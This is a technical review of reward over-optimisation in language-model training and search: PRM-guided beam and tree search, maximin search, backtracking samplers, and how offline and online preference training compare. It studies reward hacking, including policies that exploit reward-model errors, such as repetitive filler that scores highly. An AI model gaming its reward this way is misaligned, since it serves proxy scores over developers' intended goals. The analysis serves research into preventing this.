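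The average for Monte Carlo tree search also depends heavily on one set of science and mathematics questions, where tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Tree search therefore seems to have made little difference to accuracy in this experiment, and it used up to eleven times as many tokens. The experiment varied the amount of optimisation only by increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20, so it can't show where accuracy peaks.

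Cinquin and colleagues attribute the result to unreliable scores for early steps. The correlation between a prefix's score and the correctness of the eventual answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on types of problems that the reward model had not been trained on. The decline with distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because early steps often leave the outcome open. If every first step led to a correct answer half the time, a perfect estimate would be 50% for all of them and would not correlate with the outcome. The comparison between methods is better evidence. Monte Carlo tree search, which relies only on scores for finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

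### How one overrated dead end wins

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse these selections mathematically. They call a prefix *viable* if some continuation reaches the correct answer, and a dead end otherwise. The reward model's score is the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

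A search that keeps only the top prefix fails as soon as one dead end outscores every viable prefix. With $n_v$ viable prefixes and $n_d$ dead ends, the probability of this is at least

$$\Phi(a)^{n_v}\,\big[\,1-\Phi(a+g)^{n_d}\,\big] \quad \text{for every cutoff } a.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$, and $g$ is the largest lead of any viable prefix over any dead end before noise, in units of $\sigma$. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix has noise above the cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one dead end has enough noise to overcome its deficit and pass the viable prefixes.

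Suppose the only viable prefix leads every dead end by $2\sigma$. A single dead end outscores it only 8% of the time, but at least one outscores it 41% of the time when there are 15 dead ends and 62% of the time when there are 63. The formula gives a lower bound of only 20% for 15 dead ends, so it can considerably understate the risk. Thrun and Schwartz described the same overestimation for value functions, but here it removes the viable prefix from the search altogether.

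#### More candidates at each step

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is viable, but it also adds dead ends that could receive a high score by chance. Joo and Klabjan conclude that the result depends on which effect is stronger. Their formula can't determine which one is, because it gives only a minimum failure rate, and the actual rate may not rise or fall with that minimum.

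We can calculate the actual rate in a simple case. Suppose that 5% of candidates are viable, that they score $2\sigma$ higher on average than every dead end, and that all scores have the same noise. The third column below gives the chance that the top-scoring candidate is viable. The last column gives the same chance when one candidate in 200 is a kind of dead end, such as repetitive filler, that always gets the highest score.

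| Candidates | At least one is viable | Top candidate is viable | With rare overrated filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| 16 | 56% | 38% | 35% |
| 64 | 96% | 68% | 49% |
| 256 | 100% | 88% | 24% |

If the noise is equal, more candidates always help, as in best-of-N with independent error, because a higher score is always better evidence that a prefix is viable. More candidates hurt only in the last column, where the reward model systematically overrates something rare. The repetitive endings that Snell and colleagues found plausibly result from this kind of error. Random noise explains why search falls well short of its potential, but systematic errors better explain why a larger search can do worse than a smaller one.

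#### Longer solutions

A search that keeps one prefix must choose a viable one at every step, so the risk of failure grows with the length of the solution. If it chooses a viable prefix 98% of the time, it is still on a viable path after 10 steps in 82% of cases, and after 50 steps in 36%. Joo and Klabjan assume that the scores become more accurate towards the end of a solution, so later choices may be safer even though the total risk still grows.

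The analysis treats each failure as permanent. By definition, no continuation of a dead end can succeed, but a language model can sometimes detect a mistake, flag it in its output and start again. If a model does this well, almost every prefix is viable in the strict sense, and in practice a bad selection wastes text and lowers the chance of success.

#### More prefixes kept

Keeping several prefixes makes the search less likely to discard the only viable one. If it keeps four of 16 candidates, it loses that prefix only when at least four dead ends outscore it. In the example with a $2\sigma$ lead, this cuts the chance of failure from 41% to 11%.

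That calculation assumes independent errors, but candidates that share most of their text probably share errors too. If the reward model overrates one mistaken approach, four versions of that approach can fill all four places.

### Keeping prefixes that differ

The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose, *maximin search*, trades a high score against similarity among the kept prefixes. Let $s_i$ be the score of candidate $i$, let $q_i$ be 1 if the search keeps it and 0 otherwise, and let $K_{ij}$ measure the similarity of two candidates, from 0 to 1. The method chooses a fixed number of prefixes to maximise

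$$\sum_i q_i s_i \;-\; B\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}.$$

For example, suppose the search keeps two prefixes, with $B = 0.3$. Candidate A scores 0.90, candidate B is almost a copy of A and scores 0.89, and candidate C takes a different approach and scores 0.80. If A and B have a similarity of 1, keeping both gives $1.79 - 0.3\sqrt{4} = 1.19$. If A and C have a similarity of 0, keeping them gives $1.70 - 0.3\sqrt{2} \approx 1.28$. The search therefore keeps C instead of B.

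The square root comes from a worst-case argument. Joo and Klabjan assume that the reward model's error varies smoothly, so similar prefixes have similar errors, and that $B$ limits the error's overall size. The penalty is then exactly the largest total error that the kept prefixes could have, and the whole expression is a lower bound on their total true value. This applies the pessimism used in offline learning to a set of prefixes instead of a policy.

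The method is a limited form of pessimism, however. When the search keeps only one prefix, the penalty is $B$ for every candidate, so the ranking doesn't change. The method therefore can't penalise a prefix for being unfamiliar, as a penalty based on the training data might. It only avoids relying on several prefixes that could all be wrong for the same reason. The worst-case guarantee also requires a suitable $B$, which in practice comes from a rule of thumb based on how much the scores vary within a solution.

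Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, guided by a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The tests used GSM8K, MATH and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 or 64 parallel solutions. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model and problems | Solutions | Best-of-N | Plain beam search | Maximin search |
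|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, MATH | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi, MATH | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 17–35% over plain beam search, but these are relative gains, and the low AIME scores inflate them. A rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. Across all 16 comparisons, the change ranges from −0.2 to +7.8 percentage points and averages about 2. The text also describes one AIME 2024 result as a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, but the results table lists 7.8% and 8.9%.

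The comparison with best-of-N is more informative. Plain beam search did worse than best-of-N in 9 of the 16 comparisons, while maximin search never did worse and beat best-of-N by an average of 1.4 points. In a smaller test on 100 MATH problems, Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 caused a relative drop in accuracy of 12.7% for plain beam search and 1.4% for maximin search. This noise is independent for each prefix, so the test provides little evidence about the shared errors that motivated the method.

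### Step-level coverage and accumulating errors

Scoring partial outputs can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a good output when the reference policy has poor coverage. Suppose the best policy under a KL penalty makes each of 50 steps twice as probable as the reference policy does. The complete output is then $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as probable. Drawing complete outputs from the reference policy until one is acceptable could take about that many attempts. A sampler that can score each step accurately needs only about two attempts per step, or 100 in total.

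*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) calls the larger ratio *sequence-level coverage* and the smaller one *action-level coverage*. The step-by-step method needs a value for each prefix, which should equal the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over completions drawn from the reference policy. Choosing each step in proportion to its reference probability times the value of the resulting prefix reproduces the best policy exactly if the values are exact, but small errors in them can add up.

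The main example uses strings of the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$. The reference policy picks each letter with equal probability, and the goal is to sample evenly from the strings that contain no $c$. A learned value function is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in $a$ by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sampler picks $a$ 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

On a string of 100 letters, this shift is small compared with ordinary variation. On 10,000 letters, the sampler writes about 5,240 a's, whereas an even sampler would write 5,000, give or take 50, so their outputs barely overlap. For strings of length $H$, the distance between the two distributions grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it reaches its maximum. Every string still avoids the letter c, so the reward does not fall, but the outputs lose balance and variety.

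A second example does show a loss of reward. The value function is correct but one step late, so the score of a prefix depends on everything except its latest step. All the candidates for the next step therefore get the same score, and the sampler behaves exactly like the reference policy and earns no more reward. A bad step affects the score only after the sampler has taken the following step, and a sampler that only moves forward cannot go back to change it.

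### A random walk that can backtrack

The algorithm proposed by Rohatgi and colleagues, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), can also delete the latest step. It treats the possible prefixes as a tree and walks through it at random. At each move it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses between these options, with probabilities proportional to their weights:

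- It adds a step, with a weight equal to the step's reference probability times the learned value of the longer prefix.
- It deletes the latest step, with a weight equal to the learned value of the current prefix.

In the three-letter example, exact values would make adding and deleting equally likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a prefix ending in a has too high a value, so the walk adds too many a's but also removes more of them. When it moves, it deletes a final a 51.2% of the time and a final b only 48.8% of the time.

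These corrections balance exactly. Give the link between each prefix $v$ and its parent the weight $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,\hat V(v)$, where $\hat V$ is the learned value. The walk then crosses each link in proportion to its weight. After enough moves, the chance of finding it at a given place is proportional to the total weight of the links there. A complete output $y$ has only one link, so its share is proportional to

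$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\hat V(y).$$

If $\hat V(y)$ is the exact $\exp(r/\beta)$ for complete outputs, these shares match the best policy, even though the values of partial outputs are wrong. Errors in those values only affect how long the walk takes.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this time is manageable if every partial value is correct to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a run needs about $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves. Many runs stop at an unfinished output, so producing a complete one can take about $H^3$ moves. For $H = 50$ steps, that is 125,000 moves, far more than the 50 steps of ordinary writing but far fewer than $2^{50}$.

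#### Average accuracy is not enough

A learned value function is unlikely to be that accurate on every prefix. A second theorem requires accuracy only on average, over prefixes that the best policy would generate. Its weaker conclusion is that the algorithm gives most good outputs a probability not too far below the best policy's. If developers can measure the true reward, they can then sample several outputs and pick the best.

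Training usually makes the value function accurate only on average over the reference policy's outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is not enough for any algorithm that depends on the learned values. In their example, the first half of every good output is all zeros. With strings of 40 symbols, the reference policy writes those 20 zeros about once in a million attempts. The value function can be useless after that opening and still have an average error of about one in a million, which is the same coverage problem found elsewhere in offline learning.

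Beam search can fail even when the values are exact. The value of a prefix is the average reward the reference policy would earn from there, not the highest reward possible. Suppose that a string of 20 binary digits earns a reward of 1 if it starts with 0 and its last ten digits are all 0. A string that starts with 1 earns 1/512, and any other string earns nothing. After an opening 0, the reference policy succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the prefix 0 has half the value of the prefix 1. Unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes, beam search drops every string that starts with 0 and finishes with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that chooses outputs in proportion to their reward earns at least 1/3 on average.

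#### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks where a program can check the result, usually with a learned value function. On the three-letter task, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than sampling without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. On another task, where values were very hard to learn at some positions, it also found correct outputs faster.

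Next they trained a language model to write balanced brackets and asked it to complete unusual openings. None of the settings they tried for two standard methods clearly beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, even though those methods could use just as many queries to the language model. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's outputs had a more accurate spread of lengths, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but no better spread of data types. The final task was to write sentences without the letter e, with values from a fixed formula instead of a learned function. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those written without backtracking.

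These experiments stopped each walk at its first complete output to save time. Stopping there can bias the results, and the theorems do not cover it. None of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether backtracking would prevent the losses that Yu and colleagues measured.

### Which errors each repair can fix

Suppose the reward model overrates a wrong substitution at the third step of a solution. If the error is isolated, a wider beam is enough, because a correct alternative probably still ranks among the top few. If the reward model overrates every version of the same substitution, those versions can fill the beam, and maximin search is more likely to leave room for a different approach. But neither method can return to the correct prefixes once it has pruned them all.

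Backtracking can return to an earlier step if the problem shows up in later scores. If the solution runs into a contradiction at step six and its score drops, the walk becomes more likely to delete steps and may get back to step three. That takes several deletions in a row, which is one reason the method needs so many moves. Cinquin and colleagues found that scores were most informative near the end of a solution, and backtracking should help most under that condition.

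The language models in the mathematics experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than those of 2026. Stronger models write a larger share of viable steps, which in Joo and Klabjan's theory lowers the risk at each selection. But they can also attempt problems with longer solutions, where the risk compounds over more steps. The sizes of the losses above may therefore be a poor guide to current systems, even if the mechanism is the same.

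Changing the search cannot correct an error in the score of the finished output. VGB's exact guarantee assumes that this score is the true reward, which is reasonable for a program that passes its tests but not for an answer that only a learned reward model has judged. In the two-drug example, we could choose whether to prescribe drug A in the first step and drug B in the second. The additive reward model would still give the finished combination a score of 6. At $\beta = 0.5$, a walk that backtracked perfectly would prescribe both drugs to 86% of patients, as the KL-penalised policy does.

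## Experiments that compare frozen feedback with new feedback

Training on human feedback can violate the assumptions that offline learning theory makes about where its data come from. Experiments provide evidence about four of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy wrote the recorded outputs | Standard analyses of DPO and of the chi-squared penalty | Developers reuse comparisons between other models' answers |
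| The data cover what the optimised policy will write | Guarantees for methods without pessimism | Optimisation favours outputs that are rare or absent in the data |
| The reward model stays accurate as the policy moves | Developers who judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs | The policy's outputs become less like the ones that raters saw |
| A conservative start makes later training safer | Developers who train on fixed data first and continue with fresh outputs | A policy with little variety may write few good outputs to learn from |

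The terms "offline" and "online" are confusing here, because an experiment can renew the text, the labels or both. It helps to separate three procedures:

- *Fixed-pair training* uses recorded outputs and recorded labels, as ordinary DPO does.
- *Fresh-sample training* has the current policy write new outputs, which a frozen reward model then scores. PPO usually works this way.
- *Relabelling* collects new judgements of the current policy's outputs.

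Many papers call fresh-sample training "online", although it uses no more human feedback than fixed-pair training does.

### Data from a different policy

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether answers from a stronger model are better training data than the reference policy's own. Using a policy of 770 million parameters and a gold model of 11 billion, they trained the policy with IPO, a squared-error variant of DPO, on pairs of answers that a much better policy had written. The trained policy improved only slightly on its starting point, and its win rate stayed low.

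In theory, the best policy under IPO's loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats one of its answers. This result requires $\mu$ to give every possible answer some probability. In practice, a strong policy's answers cover a small region that the starting policy seldom reaches.

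IPO's loss is at its minimum when training has raised the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's by $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting policy gives each answer a probability of one in a billion, training can meet this target by raising the winner to 12 in a billion and lowering the loser to 0.08 in a billion. The policy would still almost never write either answer.

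Tang, Guo and colleagues also varied the source of each answer in a pair. Training worked better on pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy than on pairs from two later policies, even when those two differed greatly in quality. How close the answers were to the starting policy therefore seemed to matter more than their quality or the contrast between them. Their ordinary datasets roughly met this condition because they had first fine-tuned the starting policy on both answers in every pair. Developers who reuse other models' answers could also fine-tune the starting policy on them first.

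### Fresh samples with frozen feedback

In their main experiment, Tang, Guo and colleagues compared fixed-pair with fresh-sample training on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The gold model relabelled the pairs in each dataset. In fixed-pair training, the policy learned directly from these labels. In fresh-sample training, they used the same labels to fit a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled new pairs that the policy generated during training. Both used the IPO loss.

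The win rate rose and then fell under both procedures as the KL divergence grew. Fresh-sample training generally had a higher win rate at a given divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for fixed-pair training but only one setting for fresh-sample training, which makes the advantage of fresh samples more convincing.

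This result is surprising because the fresh text adds no information about what raters prefer. Any advantage must come from how well each procedure uses the same feedback.

Fresh samples may help simply because a changing policy writes a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang, Guo and colleagues saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from a fresh-sample run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the original run. Shuffling them keeps the same text and labels, but the new policy no longer sees each pair at the point in training when it would be likely to write that text itself.

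The shuffled data were not much better than the ordinary fixed pairs, except on general chat, where they came close to fresh samples. Light shuffling did no harm. So for this loss, having the right text somewhere in the dataset is not enough.

Coverage explained more under other conditions. When the policy trained only on the winning answer in each pair, shuffled data did about as well as fresh samples. On two of three tasks, the difference between shuffled and fresh data also narrowed as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The difference between ordinary fixed pairs and fresh samples narrowed too, but more slowly. The shuffling experiment is therefore evidence that coverage isn't the whole explanation, though it may still be part of it.

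### Drift that fixed pairs leave unchecked

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that fixed-pair methods need better coverage than reward-model methods do. Their argument uses three possible answers, only two of which the reference policy ever produces. Suppose that DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both of those answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, each then gets $e^{-0.1} \approx 90.5\%$ of its correct probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy never produces that answer.

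Training against a separate reward model avoids this if the model's scores are bounded and the KL penalty applies to the policy's own outputs. With scores between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. This limit is loose, allowing 20 nats when $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues accept that a bounded divergence still permits very large probability ratios, so their result distinguishes the two approaches but does not show that either is safe.

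The proof suggests a simple fix, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's current outputs. These outputs need no labels or reward-model scores. Song and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using three random seeds per method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
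|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The improvement is only about two standard errors for the smaller model but more than five for the larger one. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general chat with DPO lowered its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while training it with HyPO left the score nearly unchanged at 8.09.

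Newly generated text can therefore help even when nobody evaluates it, because it can be used to measure how far the policy has moved. But HyPO and DPO finished at different divergences, so stopping DPO earlier might provide part of HyPO's advantage. HyPO still had lower win rates than PPO, which uses a reward model in addition to new text.

### Other explanations for the gap

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes much of the gap between offline and iterative training to the separate preference model. It compares ordinary DPO with iterative DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes several answers and is trained on the pair that a frozen preference model separates most. Both methods began with the same recorded comparisons and the same Pythia models, with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative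 DPO did better at both sizes. The separate preference model also estimated the gold model's preferences more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did, including on newly written answers.

If the preference model is the main advantage, it should help even without fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the model's estimated probabilities as labels for the recorded pairs. Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, and one rater chose A. If the label is that single choice, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, but with a label of 60%, the loss is lowest when A leads by 0.41 points. They report that this method performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

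Tang, Guo and colleagues also found that preference models ranked pairs more accurately than policies did, but they doubted that this explained the gap. Their policies trained on fixed pairs ranked 60–70% of the recorded pairs correctly, while those trained on fresh samples ranked less than 50% correctly but wrote better answers. The two studies are compatible because a policy that ranks recorded pairs well need not write well, but may still learn more from accurate labels than from noisy ones.

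Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, go further and argue that fresh sampling is incidental. They modify DPO and similar losses to imitate how people misjudge probabilities, and train selectively on existing data. The modified losses matched fresh-sample methods even with data from other policies, and ran up to six times faster. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that fresh samples are indispensable, but it is compatible with the finding that ordinary losses use distant data badly, because the modified losses select which data to learn from.

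Fresh samples can also do worse. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, fixed-pair DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200 and kept the gain. Fresh-sample DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more, although the same external reward model scored the answers. The proposed explanation is that a frozen reward model does less harm when it labels a dataset once than when the policy can keep adapting to its errors. This is plausible, but unstable training could produce the same pattern. *CroCo* also used only 16 responses in this comparison because of limited compute.

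### A reward model's accuracy as the policy moves

In the experiments by Tang, Guo and colleagues, the preference model agreed with the gold model less often as training went on and the policy moved away from the recorded answers. Each measurement used only about 64 pairs, so its standard error was about 5 percentage points, but the overall decline fits the later fall in win rates. Fresh samples let the policy correct its own mistakes but not the preference model's.

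Tang, Chen and He call this *reward shift*, and their amplification factor limits how far it can magnify the reward model's error. They also identify a problem with the KL penalty. Developers usually estimate it by averaging the log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over sampled outputs. Because a few extreme values can dominate this average, they often clip each value to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Clipping changes the penalised objective by at most

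$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(|\ell| - \tau,\, 0)\big],$$

and drawing more samples does not remove this error.

The policy in the earlier example gives a probability of 0.1 to an output that the reference policy generates one time in a million. The log-ratio is 11.5, so this output contributes 1.15 nats to the KL divergence. Clipping the log-ratio at $\tau = 5$ reduces the contribution to 0.5 nats, and it would still be 0.5 if the reference policy generated the output one time in a trillion. Clipping therefore removes the extra penalty on the outputs that the data cover worst.

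Tang, Chen and He suggest choosing $\tau$ to balance this bias against sampling noise. For $n$ prompts with one output each, and 95% confidence, their rule clips a fraction $4\sqrt{\ln(80)/(2n)}$ of the log-ratios. This is 6% for 10,000 prompts and 19% for 1,000.

The rule can have the bad side effect of removing almost all of a risky output's contribution. In the example, only 10% of outputs have a large log-ratio, so with 1,000 prompts the rule must clip those log-ratios to the level of the other 90%. This sets $\tau$ at 0.105, and the risky output contributes about 0.01 nats instead of 1.15. The rule tightens a bound on how accurately developers can estimate the objective, so a developer who wants protection from over-optimisation needs a different criterion.

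### What relabelling changes

New labels address reward shift directly. Suppose that half of the labelled outputs come from the reference policy and half from the current policy $\pi$. The coverage coefficient of $\pi$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\tfrac12 \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \tfrac12 \pi}\right] \le 2,$$

so the amplification factor is at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. In the example above it was about 100 before relabelling. The risky output also makes up 5% of the new dataset, so raters see it often enough to correct its score. This protection covers only the policy that wrote the new outputs. When the optimiser moves on, it can find errors elsewhere.

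*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that collecting new labels on the policy's own outputs each round makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of rounds, if each batch of labels is large enough. Each update produces a policy whose outputs are more informative about the best policy. A learner that can use only the initial policy's outputs improves more slowly, however it processes them. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry raters and policies with a simple linear form, so it doesn't cover the errors of a neural reward model.

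#### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested relabelling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of its answers, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on the labels. PPO then optimised a policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps. Most versions used eight random seeds.

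Over-optimisation decreased with each round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences when the policy restarted from the original model each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round these models had four times as much data as the first round's model, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data reduces over-optimisation. Training on only the latest round's labels is a cleaner test, because the amount of data stays the same. Models trained this way also did much better than a single round, so collecting labels where the policy had moved helped.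 Collecting all four batches of labels from the original policy would show how much of the gain from using all rounds came from the amount of data alone.

Keeping the earlier reward models worked less well than keeping the data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models' scores or parameters was no better than using only the latest reward model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling all the labels.

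Policies that restarted each round from the original model were the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from parameters between the previous round's initial and final ones. These policies improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. Better labels for the reward model therefore do not necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited an earlier reward model.

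#### Labels after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared different frequencies of relabelling with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, supplied the preference labels. One method collected all its labels on the initial policy's answers. Another retrained from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and two more updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64.

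The most efficient method needed fewer than 20,000 new labels to match the performance achieved with 200,000 labels on the initial policy's answers. It used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and chose pairs of answers likely to be informative. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiment. The tenfold reduction also combines the effects of several improvements, so it doesn't measure the effect of new labels alone.

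Even with frequent labels, earlier methods of this kind improved at first and then collapsed. The policy update in these experiments multiplies the gradient for an answer by its estimated chance of beating its rival minus one half, so an answer with a 60% chance gets a weight of 0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every weight. With a constant of 0.01, the weights would be 0.11 and −0.09, and the update would slightly favour text that the policy had just written. When they updated the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive, which agrees with the case that Zhang and colleagues make for a separate preference model.

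#### New labels for old outputs

Researchers can also collect new labels without generating new outputs. In *OPRIDE* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues do this for simulated robots. They keep a fixed set of recorded trajectories and ask for comparisons of the pairs whose relative value is most uncertain, according to an ensemble of value functions. As few as ten comparisons gave good results on some manipulation tasks. To limit over-optimisation, they also reduce the discount factor where the value estimates disagree most, so uncertain future rewards count for less.

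Well-chosen comparisons make better use of the raters' time, but they can't extend the data's support. In the two-drug example, new comparisons among the three recorded options would not help. The lower discount factor would not help either, because the prescription is a single decision with no later rewards to discount.

### Whether a conservative start is safer

Developers often train a policy on fixed pairs with a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy, and then continue with fresh samples. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a more conservative start leads to more reward hacking later, contrary to the usual argument that a policy that starts close to familiar text will exploit the reward model less.

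In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's chat comparisons, at three penalty strengths. Each version was then optimised on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The reward used for optimisation was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter models, also trained on UltraFeedback, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

| DPO penalty $\beta$ | Damage score | Ensemble disagreement |
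|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage scores rise with the penalty, but there are only three, and they would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05, which no exact rank test can produce from three points. It gives no results from repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between random seeds. The curve fitted to the scores adds no evidence, because it has three adjustable parameters and passes through three points exactly, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

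#### The damage score

The score itself is also doubtful. At each step $t$, Sahoo and colleagues calculate the gap

$$G(t) = \frac{\text{proxy}(t)}{|\text{proxy}(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{\text{true}(t)}{|\text{true}(0)| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The damage score is the area under this curve where it is positive. For the least conservative policy, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of exactly zero would explain this, since a later accuracy of 36% divided by $\varepsilon$ is about 3 million.

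If that happened, every later measurement with a correct answer gave a huge negative gap and added nothing to the damage score. The least conservative policy's low score could then be due to chance in its first batch. The gap was mostly negative in all three runs. The paper describes this as the proxy overestimating true performance, but by the paper's own definition, a negative gap means that the true reward grew more than the proxy did, relative to their starting values.

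#### The proposed mechanism

The three policies started with almost the same *entropy* (the variety of a policy's outputs), between 0.81 and 0.82. During later training, the most conservative policy gained a little entropy and the least conservative one lost a little. Neither result fits Sahoo and colleagues' argument that a strong penalty reduces entropy and that the policy then quickly learns to exploit errors in the reward model during later training. The changes in entropy are the reverse of what they would predict.

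The proof has a similar problem. The paper states that entropy falls or stays the same as $\beta$ rises, but the derivative in its appendix is positive, which means entropy rises. That derivative also omits a term for the reference policy, so it holds only if the reference policy gives every output the same probability.

Strengthening the penalty can raise or lower the policy's entropy. Suppose the reference policy writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and B scores 2.2 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes each about half the time. Entropy is lower both with a very strong penalty, which returns the policy to 90% and 10%, and with a very weak one, which makes it write B almost every time.

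Other measurements also fit the mechanism poorly. The most conservative policy's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's were, although the paper's conclusion describes conservative training as pushing answers away from those data. Disagreement among the reward models rose with the penalty, but it rose by only 3% between the two stronger penalties, while the damage score more than tripled.

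#### Confounded conditions

The experiment changed both the starting point and the penalty during later training, which was proportional to the same $\beta$ apart from a scaling factor recalculated for each batch. Either the conservative start or the different penalty could therefore have caused the result.

Reward models trained on chat comparisons were used to score mathematics. Their errors on these unfamiliar prompts could be large regardless of the starting policy. The results may therefore depend on this mismatch and may not hold for a reward model suited to its task.

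The closest other evidence favours a conservative start, since Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by returning to the original model in every round. But they compared a fresh start with a policy already trained with PPO, and did not vary the strength of DPO's penalty. A narrower claim may still be true, which is that a policy with very little variety writes so few correct answers that later training has nothing useful to reinforce.

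#### A better test

A proper test of the claim would need several changes:

- Vary the DPO penalty and the later penalty independently, so that each conservative start also trains under a weak later penalty and each loose start under a strong one.
- Use at least five DPO penalties. Five scores fall into a predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend five to eight values.
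- Repeat every condition with several random seeds and report the spread. Their own proposed benchmark asks for at least three.
- Train the reward models on comparisons of mathematical solutions, and include chat-trained models only as a separate condition.
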